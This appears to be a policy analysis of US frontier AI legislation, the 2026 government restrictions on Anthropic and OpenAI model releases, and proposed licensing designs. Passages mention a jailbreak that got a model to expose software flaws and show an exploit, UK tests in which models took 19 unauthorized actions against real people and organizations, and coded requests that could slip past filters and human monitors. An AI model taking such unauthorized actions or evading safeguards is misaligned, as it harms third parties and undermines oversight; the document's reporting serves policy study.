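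Because a company has to meet both size tests, a laboratory with little revenue could avoid most of the bill's requirements. A start-up that spent $20 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would not count as large, so it would not need a framework, audit or registration, even if it were using a very dangerous model internally. It would still have to report incidents, which the bill defines more broadly than the state laws do. "Loss of control" of a model counts as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under this rule, although the bill does not define "loss of control" and a company could dispute whether it applies.

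### Why the bill's registration is not a license

One provision sounds a lot like licensing. Under it, a large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department. This covers training and internal use as well as release.

But the statement contains only the company's names, its office addresses, its main owners and three contacts. A privately held developer must list everyone who has held a stake of 5 percent or more in the past five years. A publicly traded developer need list only owners of 50 percent or more. The company renews the statement every year, or sooner if the information changes or it transfers ownership of a model. It also pays a fee to cover the cost of running the system. The department publishes a list of companies that have filed.

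The department does not review the company's safety, and the bill gives it no grounds to refuse a statement, attach conditions to it or revoke it. A company with a reckless safety plan can therefore register if it tells the truth and pays the fee. A developer that newly qualifies as large has at least 90 days to file, so it can start before filing.

The same bill creates a real license for assessors, which shows what one for developers could look like. An applicant must submit a plan of its methods, and the department must find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The department must revoke the license if the assessor fails in specified ways. The sponsors could have written similar rules for developers, but instead required them to file a form.

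The penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is about 1 percent of average yearly spending for a company that barely qualifies as large, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The Attorney General can also ask a court to order compliance, but the company could comply by filing the form.

Registration is still useful. An agency can't inspect or warn a company it has never heard of, and the register would show who owns a private laboratory. A future Congress could also turn the register into a licensing system by adding a safety review and a power to refuse.

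### Would the bill require adequate safety?

ARI's complaint applies less well to the FRONTIER Act than to the state laws, because the bill sets a standard of adequacy. At least every six months, a very large developer's assessor would report on whether the company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as safeguards good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard would be hard to apply, because someone would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened and weigh it against benefits such as faster medical research.

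If the assessor finds the safeguards inadequate, it recommends changes. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the assessor then has seven days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company must send the Commerce Department its own account, including the assessor's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

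The company can face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for refusing the assessor access, missing one of these steps or misrepresenting the facts. These penalties do not cover having inadequate safeguards or rejecting the recommended changes, so a company could receive a damning report, publish it on time, change nothing and owe no penalty under this part of the bill. The government could then issue an emergency order, but only if the catastrophic risk was imminent.

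Another clause could close some of the gap. It gives the department 180 days from enactment to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and a demanding official might use it to write real safety standards. However, those requirements must mostly cover what a company has to explain, such as how it chooses its own risk thresholds. If the department set the thresholds itself, a developer could argue in court that the department had exceeded its authority. ARI was wrong to suggest that no proposal addressed adequacy, but right that this one does not clearly make inadequate safety illegal.

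### What the states would lose

The June draft would have displaced state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper thought the draft could override all three state frontier laws (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The July bill sets no end date for its preemption.

The bill would forbid states to adopt or enforce laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reporting. These three areas are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. A state could argue that its existing duties are not "new", but the ban on enforcing such laws, as well as adopting them, suggests that the sponsors intend to cover existing statutes. States would keep their general laws, rules for people and businesses that use AI,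 and protections for children. Their attorneys general could also receive federal reports and sue to collect the bill's penalties.

The audit clause also covers any rule on catastrophic risk that requires a developer to obtain "registration, accreditation, or other approval" before training or releasing a model, so California could not respond to a weak federal law by creating its own license.

This ban protects anyone who builds an AI model, but the bill's duties begin at 10^26 FLOP. A developer just below that threshold would have no duties under the bill, and no state could fill the gap in these three areas. The Commerce Department couldn't fill it either, because it may raise the threshold but not lower it. The gap could grow as smaller models become as capable as larger ones.

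Supporters of preemption argue that a company should not have to satisfy 50 different sets of rules. That is reasonable when the rules differ, but the three state laws are already much alike. ARI would allow preemption only in exchange for strong federal standards, and only on matters that Congress has chosen to regulate.

### Where Congress stands

Congress has not enacted the FRONTIER Act. In late August, House Democrat Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that 11 other AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no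 consensus in Congress and that the president still opposed regulation.

In the Senate, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was working with Republicans on a bill that would make developers assess and report serious risks and take steps to prevent harm (KFGO, *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill*, 2026). The Senate talks went further than the House bill on adequacy. Negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

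A duty of care would not be a license, but it would largely address ARI's complaint, because a company could break the law by being careless even if it had followed its own plan. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block certain models, with federal courts involved in the decision, though a developer could go ahead unless the government stepped in.

The Senate draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On September 16, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards set by the government and for states to keep the right to go further.

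Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 had come closer to a license than the House bill does. It would have barred developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing program, and fined violators at least $1 million a day.

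On November 19, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a second House proposal, the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), meaning that states could adopt stronger rules. Maloy, a Utah Republican, said companies should be able to show that "they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use. The announcement does not propose requiring companies to get approval first.

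## What happened when Washington controlled releases without a licensing law?

In June and July 2026, two American companies could not sell their best AI models freely until the Trump administration was satisfied with them. Congress had passed no law requiring the administration's approval, and the president had just disclaimed any licensing requirement. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning control that works like a license but that no law establishes.

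### The order of June 2

Officials disagreed about how seriously to take Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos Preview. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advised the president, suggested that the company had a "boy who cried wolf" problem (Dean Ball, Hyperdimensional, *Leviathan Waking*). A few weeks later Sacks called OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos and praised OpenAI for releasing it widely. Administration officials then argued over how strict and how compulsory a testing program should be, which delayed an executive order for weeks. In May, President Trump walked away from a draft that would have given the government 90 days with each model, and the final version cut this to 30 (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*).

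On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 required the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government would help to choose.

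Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. That disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company could not sue the government for violating section 3(c).

### Recall by export letter

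Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those other powers. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a commercial version of Mythos with strong safeguards against misuse. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12 the company received a letter barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

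Export control law lets the government require a license before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The Commerce Department can impose a license requirement by privately informing one company, without first publishing a rule. It has often sent such letters to chip and chip-equipment makers about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Anthropic letter was far broader, covering every foreigner in the world.

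The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identified two legal grounds in the letter. One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might be diverted to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for fearing diversion, but it knew of no precedent for using that fear to justify a worldwide ban.

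The department had also never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying code or technology, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power.

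No court ruled on these doubts. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Another article on Just Security had argued that the courts would immediately frustrate any permit system without a plausible basis in statute. The June 12 letter cited a statute, so a judge would have had to decide whether that statute authorized the directive.

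It is also hard to judge whether the danger justified the letter. Anthropic said the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The demonstration that the company reviewed had turned up a few minor software flaws, all already known, and Anthropic said other public models could find them too. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, reports that in one case the jailbreak also got the model to show how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government did not publish its evidence.

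On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the ban on Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, and the company said access would return the next day (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Steptoe says the Commerce Department's AI laboratory had tested the new safety filter. In his public explanation, Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, but did not say what had changed or how much risk would have been acceptable (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

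### OpenAI waits for GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) described this as the first such request before a launch. The company complied on June 26, and about 20 organizations got access. According to Steptoe, the list was secret and nobody could apply to join it. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept good tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks.

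The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, then ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman negotiated with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI made many changes during the talks (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, which followed on July 9.

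A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted", and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". But OpenAI said it had received a green light. The official was right that no published law required OpenAI to wait, but the company waited to launch until it believed the government had agreed.

### Why a company would volunteer

Suppose a model would earn its developer $10 million a day, and officials ask the company to hold it back for two weeks, which would cost $140 million. The company thinks that if it refuses, there is a one-in-four chance the government will take the model off the market for 60 days, which would cost $600 million. The expected loss from refusing is therefore $150 million, so the company agrees to wait. Officials don't have to threaten a ban for this to work, as long as they have shown they can impose one.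 The less a company knows about when they would do so or how long the ban would last, the more cautious it is likely to be.

Writing about the events of June in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every later model, which made the program "voluntary" in name only.

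The explanation is plausible, but the public evidence does not prove it. According to Axios, OpenAI had been discussing its release with officials since before June 12, and it may have cooperated partly for other reasons. The framework did not exist yet when Anthropic lost its models, so the company was not being punished for refusing to join. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government, among others, for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards. In Ball's account, officials first demanded that the company withdraw Fable, but it did not, for reasons that remain unclear. Other developers could reasonably conclude that cooperating before a launch might not protect them if officials became unhappy afterwards.

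### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. It briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and other companies on August 4, but had no plans to publish the document (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

Outsiders know about the framework mostly from unnamed people. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that present national security risks, but that neither term had a clear definition. Developers would submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review by officials from several parts of the government. Open-weight models were apparently left out. During the review, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment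 and limit its own employees' access, which would also restrict internal use.

Smaller developers worried that customers would prefer models the government had reviewed. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company that had not been briefed would also have to decide, without knowing the terms, whether to take part.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and later sued to get it (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In September it narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework itself and anything that identified its legal basis. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release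 Review Framework*, 2026). They included a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31. The government refused despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

One of the exemptions the government claimed for those seven pages covers classified information, but The Next Web had reported in August that only the tests and thresholds were classified, not the framework. The exemption may apply only to certain passages, though nobody outside the government can check.

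### A license without the procedure

The administration exercised the main powers of a licensing authority. It suspended access to Anthropic's models, restored it to selected customers first, and appears to have made wider release depend on changes to the product. But it did this without most of the procedures that ordinarily tell license applicants what they must do and let them challenge the result.

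| Part of a license | Anthropic's models, June 12 to July 1 | GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 9 | The August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard | None | None | None; thresholds are classified |
| Application | The letter required an export license, for which companies can apply | None; the company negotiated with officials | A developer may submit a model |
| Reasons | Legal grounds in a private letter, without details of the danger | None published | Unknown |
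| Deadline for a decision | None announced | None announced | Access lasts up to 30 days; any deadline for a decision is unknown |
| Appeal | A lawsuit was possible; the one customer that sued withdrew | None, since officially there was no decision | None known |

The missing standard did the most damage, because without one a company cannot prepare and a court has little basis for reviewing a decision. Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get licensed. The lack of a formal decision on GPT-5.6 had a similar effect. The White House denied that it had given permission, which also let it avoid explaining why it had taken 13 days.

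### How critics and the administration see it

Ball had called the June order a de facto licensing regime when Trump signed it, and wrote on June 16 that frontier developers now needed explicit approval "in practice". He had served in the Trump administration and said he was predisposed to sympathize with its decisions, which makes his criticism harder to dismiss as partisan. But he has since announced that he is joining OpenAI, one of the two companies affected (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

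Ball accepted that a model like Mythos concerns the state, and objected mainly to how officials had acted. Political leaders had little of the time or technical knowledge needed to judge how serious a jailbreak is. The Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, can refuse a drug only on grounds set out in law, must give its reasons in writing, and faces appeals that can end in court. Ball wanted Congress to pass a law that would restrain both the companies and the government.

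Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, was more concerned about abuse of presidential power. Conner conceded that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But Conner gave a hypothetical example in which a president used secret rules to give one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other. Conner offered no evidence of this happening. In October, Conner (2026) asked in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

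Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually favors light regulation, also spoke of a "de facto licensing regime", so the description has support from people who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, however, found that the order broadly continued the government's reliance on voluntary testing. That is a fair reading of the order's text, but the case for calling the system licensing depends largely on the export letter and the treatment of GPT-5.6.

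The administration defended its actions by saying that these models were unusually dangerous and that companies remained free to release them without permission. A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure that its safeguards were adequate. This is a serious reason to check a model before release, and the British tests of Mythos support it. But if the models were too dangerous to release unchecked, a company's freedom to ignore the check would be a defect in the system.

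### Two companies, one summer

Outsiders cannot tell whether the intervention made anyone safer or whether the changes fixed a serious problem, because the government has not published its test results. The models could still misbehave afterwards. In July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its hacking tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol (Nolan). The institute had given the models internet access and turned off key safety filters, so its results are weak evidence of how the versions that customers use behave.

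The short delays are also weak evidence that licensing would be quick. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days and GPT-5.6 was restricted for 13, but only two companies were involved and cabinet secretaries dealt with them personally. An agency with dozens of applications could not give each one that kind of attention.

Politics makes the comparison with a statutory regime even harder. Since February, Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and Ball could not tell whether the June letter was aimed at Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security. OpenAI got gentler treatment, perhaps because it had better relations with officials, or perhaps because its model was not yet on sale and a request was enough. A licensing statute could require the published standard, written reasons and appeal that were missing in June, but officials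 applying it might still favor some companies. These two cases don't show how well the statute would restrain them.

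## How would a license for a developer or model work?

*Certified Safe* details the kind of procedure that Washington's improvised controls lacked. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration and adapts most of the steps from the approval of new aircraft designs. No regulator has yet used this procedure on an AI model.

The procedure has five phases, and a developer cannot move on until the agency has approved its work so far.

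| Phase | What the developer does | What it needs in order to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Plans the model and consults the agency informally | A report of planned training compute |
| Before training | Applies for permission to train | A training authorization |
| Training | Trains under supervision and plans the safety tests | An agreed list of safety requirements, a test plan and the finished model |
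| Showing compliance | Runs the tests and argues that the model meets each requirement | A deployment card, which permits stated uses |
| After deployment | Retests the model, reports incidents and admits inspectors | Continued compliance |

### Applying to train

A developer must apply for a license if it plans to use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model. It reports its planned compute while it is still designing the model, so the agency can ignore most smaller projects from the start. The agency could also require an application for a model slightly below the threshold or one with an unusual design.

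A board of independent machine-learning experts and senior officials then judges the application. *Certified Safe* puts the agency in the Department of Energy as an example. Smith also considers that department, because it has national laboratories and experience with nuclear secrets, but considers the Commerce Department and a new agency too.

The application has five parts:

- a full description of the model, its training data and its intended users
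- a training timetable, with the number of operations in each stage
- forecasts of what the model will be able to do at set points during training
- safety measures for training and early testing
- evidence that the data center, and any other place that holds the model, is secure

The forecasts matter most, because they determine how much protection the developer has to install. For example, a developer might predict that its model will solve 40 to 50 percent of a set of hacking tasks halfway through training. The agency would then require protections that could also handle a somewhat stronger model. Developers have a reason to forecast accurately, because forecasting too high means paying for protections they don't need, and forecasting too low risks a halt later. But forecasting methods can miss abilities that appear suddenly, and such abilities are a large part of the case for licensing.

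*Certified Safe* would rate each data center's security by the strongest attacker it could keep out, up to a foreign state's hackers. Smith would add limits on who can access the model, checks for disloyal insiders and protections built into the hardware. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers keep a register of safety incidents and assess risks before each new training run. They also suggest that the government help smaller firms with the cost.

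### Supervised training

Training a frontier model takes months. During that time, the developer saves intermediate versions and tests each one, while inspectors check that the developer is following the authorized plan.

If the model in the example solves 70 percent of the hacking tasks at the halfway point, the developer must revise its later forecasts and may have to tighten security. The board can also halt training. It might do this if a model already matched the best in the world a third of the way through training and was still improving fast, or if the board would have refused permission at the start had it seen the new forecasts.

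During the same months, the agency and the developer agree on what the finished model must achieve. In aviation, these requirements are precise. For example, each emergency light must keep working for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The Federal Aviation Administration adds special conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380.

AI has no comparable rulebook, and *Certified Safe* does not try to write one. It rates producing a comprehensive list of requirements as a "deep" challenge, meaning approval regulation cannot succeed without significant further work on it. Its examples of precise requirements concern lesser harms. A chatbot might need a low enough score on a test for biased answers, and a model that browses the web might have to obey websites' instructions to automated visitors. A requirement that a model not help anyone build a biological weapon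 is far more important but much harder to express as a number.

### Making a safety case

When training ends, the developer runs the agreed tests. It must try to draw out the model's worst behavior, using tools that real users would have. Officials watch some of the tests, repeat a sample of them and may keep the choice of sample secret. They have full access to the model, including its weights. (A later section covers outside testers.)

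No single test can show that a system meets a broad requirement, so the developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *Certified Safe* recommends drawing the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which engineers have used for submarines, railways and air traffic control. The diagram is a tree with the claim the developer has to prove at the top, smaller claims that would together establish it below, and the evidence for each at the bottom.

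Suppose the top claim is that a public chatbot will not give a non-expert serious help with a biological weapon. The developer might divide this into three smaller claims:

- A filter blocks dangerous requests. The evidence is a test in which it stopped 99 out of 100.
- Staff notice users who get past the filter. The evidence is an exercise in which they caught 19 out of 20.
- Nobody can steal the model and run it without these protections. The evidence is a series of attempted break-ins by hired hackers.

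If the two protections fail independently, multiplying the first two failure rates suggests that only 1 dangerous request in 2,000 would get through unnoticed. But if users could disguise their requests with a code that fooled both the filter and the staff, the true rate might be as high as 1 in 100. A diagram makes assumptions like independence easier to find, though it can't show whether the developer has thought of every danger.

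The argument also depends on how the developer releases the model. If the developer published the weights, users could remove the filter and no staff would be monitoring use. The developer would have to show instead that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge and that users could not easily teach it to the model.

If the evidence is insufficient, the board can ask for more or decide that the model does not meet the requirement. The developer may then change the model, which means repeating much of the testing, or ask to release it more narrowly, such as only to vetted laboratories. If the board is satisfied, it issues a deployment card. Any use the card does not list is illegal, and the card can require monitoring or an emergency shutdown procedure.

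### By when must the agency decide?

*Certified Safe* proposes that the agency and the developer agree on a timetable for each project. The developer would hand in results as they arrive so that officials could start checking early, and may have to wait longer if it misses its own dates. Other regulators have fixed time limits, such as the FDA's limit of 30 days to review a plan for testing a new drug on people.

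The law must also say what happens if the agency is late. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, proposes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, evaluate the most capable models before public release. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would protect companies from a slow agency, but it would also let Congress end the checks by cutting the agency's budget. If a missed deadline counted as a refusal instead, the same cut would stop new releases. As a compromise, a statute could let the agency extend the deadline once if it gave written reasons.

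### One gate or two?

A legislature could require developers to get permission only at release, or also before training. *Certified Safe* includes both requirements but accepts that a law might start with release and add the requirement before training later, when models become more attractive to thieves.

Before training, the agency has no model to test, so it can judge only the plans, the forecasts and the security. At release it can test the model, but a company that had just spent $1 billion on training would press hard for approval and, if refused, would be tempted to use the model internally. Objections cost less to address before training starts. Anderljung and colleagues add that overseeing development would keep the agency informed, so it could adapt its rules faster.

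But an extra approval step can delay a developer. If the developer's chips cost $5 million a day and sit idle for 60 days while the agency reviews the application, the delay costs $300 million. The cost is lower if the developer can use the chips for something else in the meantime.

*Certified Safe* treats internal use as a kind of deployment that needs approval, with requirements suited to that use. For example, a model that only trusted employees can use might face fewer tests for bias. A training license would also cover research prototypes like the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in, if they were above the compute threshold.

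### When the model changes

Under *Certified Safe*, a developer that adjusts a model after release, for instance to fix a safety problem, would notify the agency and could usually keep selling the model in the meantime. After a significant change, the developer would repeat a sample of the tests. A model can also become more dangerous without being altered, because other people write better software to use with it, so the developer and the agency would retest it periodically with the best tools available. The certificate would not need regular renewal.

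Defining a significant change is the hard part. The FRONTIER Act's definition is mostly about how the developer offers the model. Its examples are adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further) and publishing the weights, when the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. After a significant change, the developer would have to publish a new report on the model's capabilities and risks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The definition is less clear about extra training that makes a model better at hacking while the product looks the same. The Commerce Department would have 180 days from enactment to write criteria.

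A framework published in June by Anthropic (2026) has a different test, under which developers would publish a new safety document when they publicly release a model that is materially more capable than any of their earlier ones, or that has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. Small updates could add up to a material change without triggering this test. Ten updates that each raise a model's score by 3 percent raise it by 34 percent in total, but none of them may look material compared with the version before. Comparing each update with the last fully tested version would solve this problem.

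### When the agency withdraws permission

A license lasts only while its holder meets the conditions. Smith suggests that one condition could be monitoring what users ask and what the model answers, to catch dangers that the tests missed. In *Certified Safe*, officials inspect more often where the risk is higher and, depending on what they find, can fine the developer or suspend or revoke its certificate.

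Suspending a popular model would also disrupt the hospitals, banks and software companies that had built products on it. The agency could reduce this harm by letting customers go back to an older approved version, if the fault was only in the new one.

### Which models are large enough?

Developers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

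Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

This is just above the 10^26 threshold in the FRONTIER Act. If the developer stopped at 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25 and the bill would not cover the model. Many models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. If this model used a tenth of its parameters, training would take just 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, though the developer could still describe it as a trillion-parameter model.

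The formula leaves out later training, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) cite industry estimates that later training takes 10 to 20 percent of total training compute, and they expect the share to grow. If a developer spent 9 × 10^25 FLOP on initial training and this was 80 percent of the total, the total would be about 1.13 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer would need to report only if the law counted later training, as the FRONTIER Act does.

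Other questions about counting compute are harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute it used to generate artificial training data, and whether compute should count twice when a training run fails and restarts. They also ask what happens when a model keeps learning after release. The answers could decide whether the law covers a model, so companies would have a reason to argue for low totals.

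Anthropic's framework sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the bill's. But it applies only to developers that also earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development each year. The bill's threshold for large developers requires both revenue and spending, over three years. The table applies both sets of rules to four invented companies whose figures stay the same for three years.

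| Largest model | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI spending | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | $2 billion | $5 billion | Very large developer, with the most duties | Covered |
| 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | $2 billion | $5 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | $10 million | $7 billion | Lowest tier, with few duties | Covered |
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | $500 million | Large developer | Not covered |

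Anthropic's rules cover more models and would apply to a rich laboratory that has not started selling anything. The bill would do more to regulate a medium-sized company with a very large model. Neither would do much to regulate a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

A law could ignore compute and apply to any model with a specified dangerous ability. Anthropic thinks this may eventually make sense. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that it would reward developers for not testing their models, since a company that never tested for hacking skills, for example, would have no evidence that the law covered its model.

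### Licensing the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should apply to companies, not particular models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They do not say how strict the law's duties should be, so their approach could support anything from disclosure to a company license.

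They argue in part that training compute has become a poor guide to ability. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Such models also do better when they have more time to reason before answering, and the compute used for that isn't part of training.

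They also point out that many dangers come from the company's conduct, which a rule about individual models would miss. A developer might fail to guard a secret training method, hire a saboteur or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. It might also run hundreds of small models together, none large enough to need a license.

The paper compares AI companies with banks. Regulators supervise a bank as a whole institution because bad management can quickly make a safe product dangerous. The FDA, by contrast, can approve each drug separately, since drugs do not usually become riskier after they leave the factory. A company that updates its models often and monitors millions of users is more like a bank than a drugmaker.

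This is a good argument for regulating companies, but a weaker one for not regulating models. A well-run developer can still build a dangerous model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and a company license does not determine who may use it. The spending test would also miss a start-up that copied last year's best model for $300 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some duties could apply to particular models, as long as those duties are part of a wider system for the company. A law could therefore license the company for its security and management, and require separate approval only for models that cross a danger threshold.

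### What the companies propose

Several of the current designs come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have to obey the rules they propose and know which rules would suit their own products and methods. Their proposals deserve attention because the companies also know more about frontier models than most outsiders do, but legislators should check who would benefit from each detail.

Anthropic's June framework would require developers to test their models rather than ask permission. The tests would cover four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would publish the results and regularly engage an independent evaluator. They would also secure their whole development environment, hire people to attack it, and tell the government what those people found.

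The framework then offers legislators several ways to block or deter unsafe models. In one of them, an agency could act if it found any of four violations:

- The developer did not complete or publish the required reports.
- The evaluator was not qualified or independent enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

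The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to release more models until it had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use. A ban on further releases works much like a suspended license, although the developer was never issued one. The framework also lists possible limits on the agency, such as making it go to court first. Another limit would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, so if the evaluator wrongly found a model safe, the agency would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, biased or short of time or access.

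OpenAI's blueprint, also from June, would require CAISI's test once the center had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. The law would set thresholds for retesting later versions, so small updates would not each need a new evaluation.

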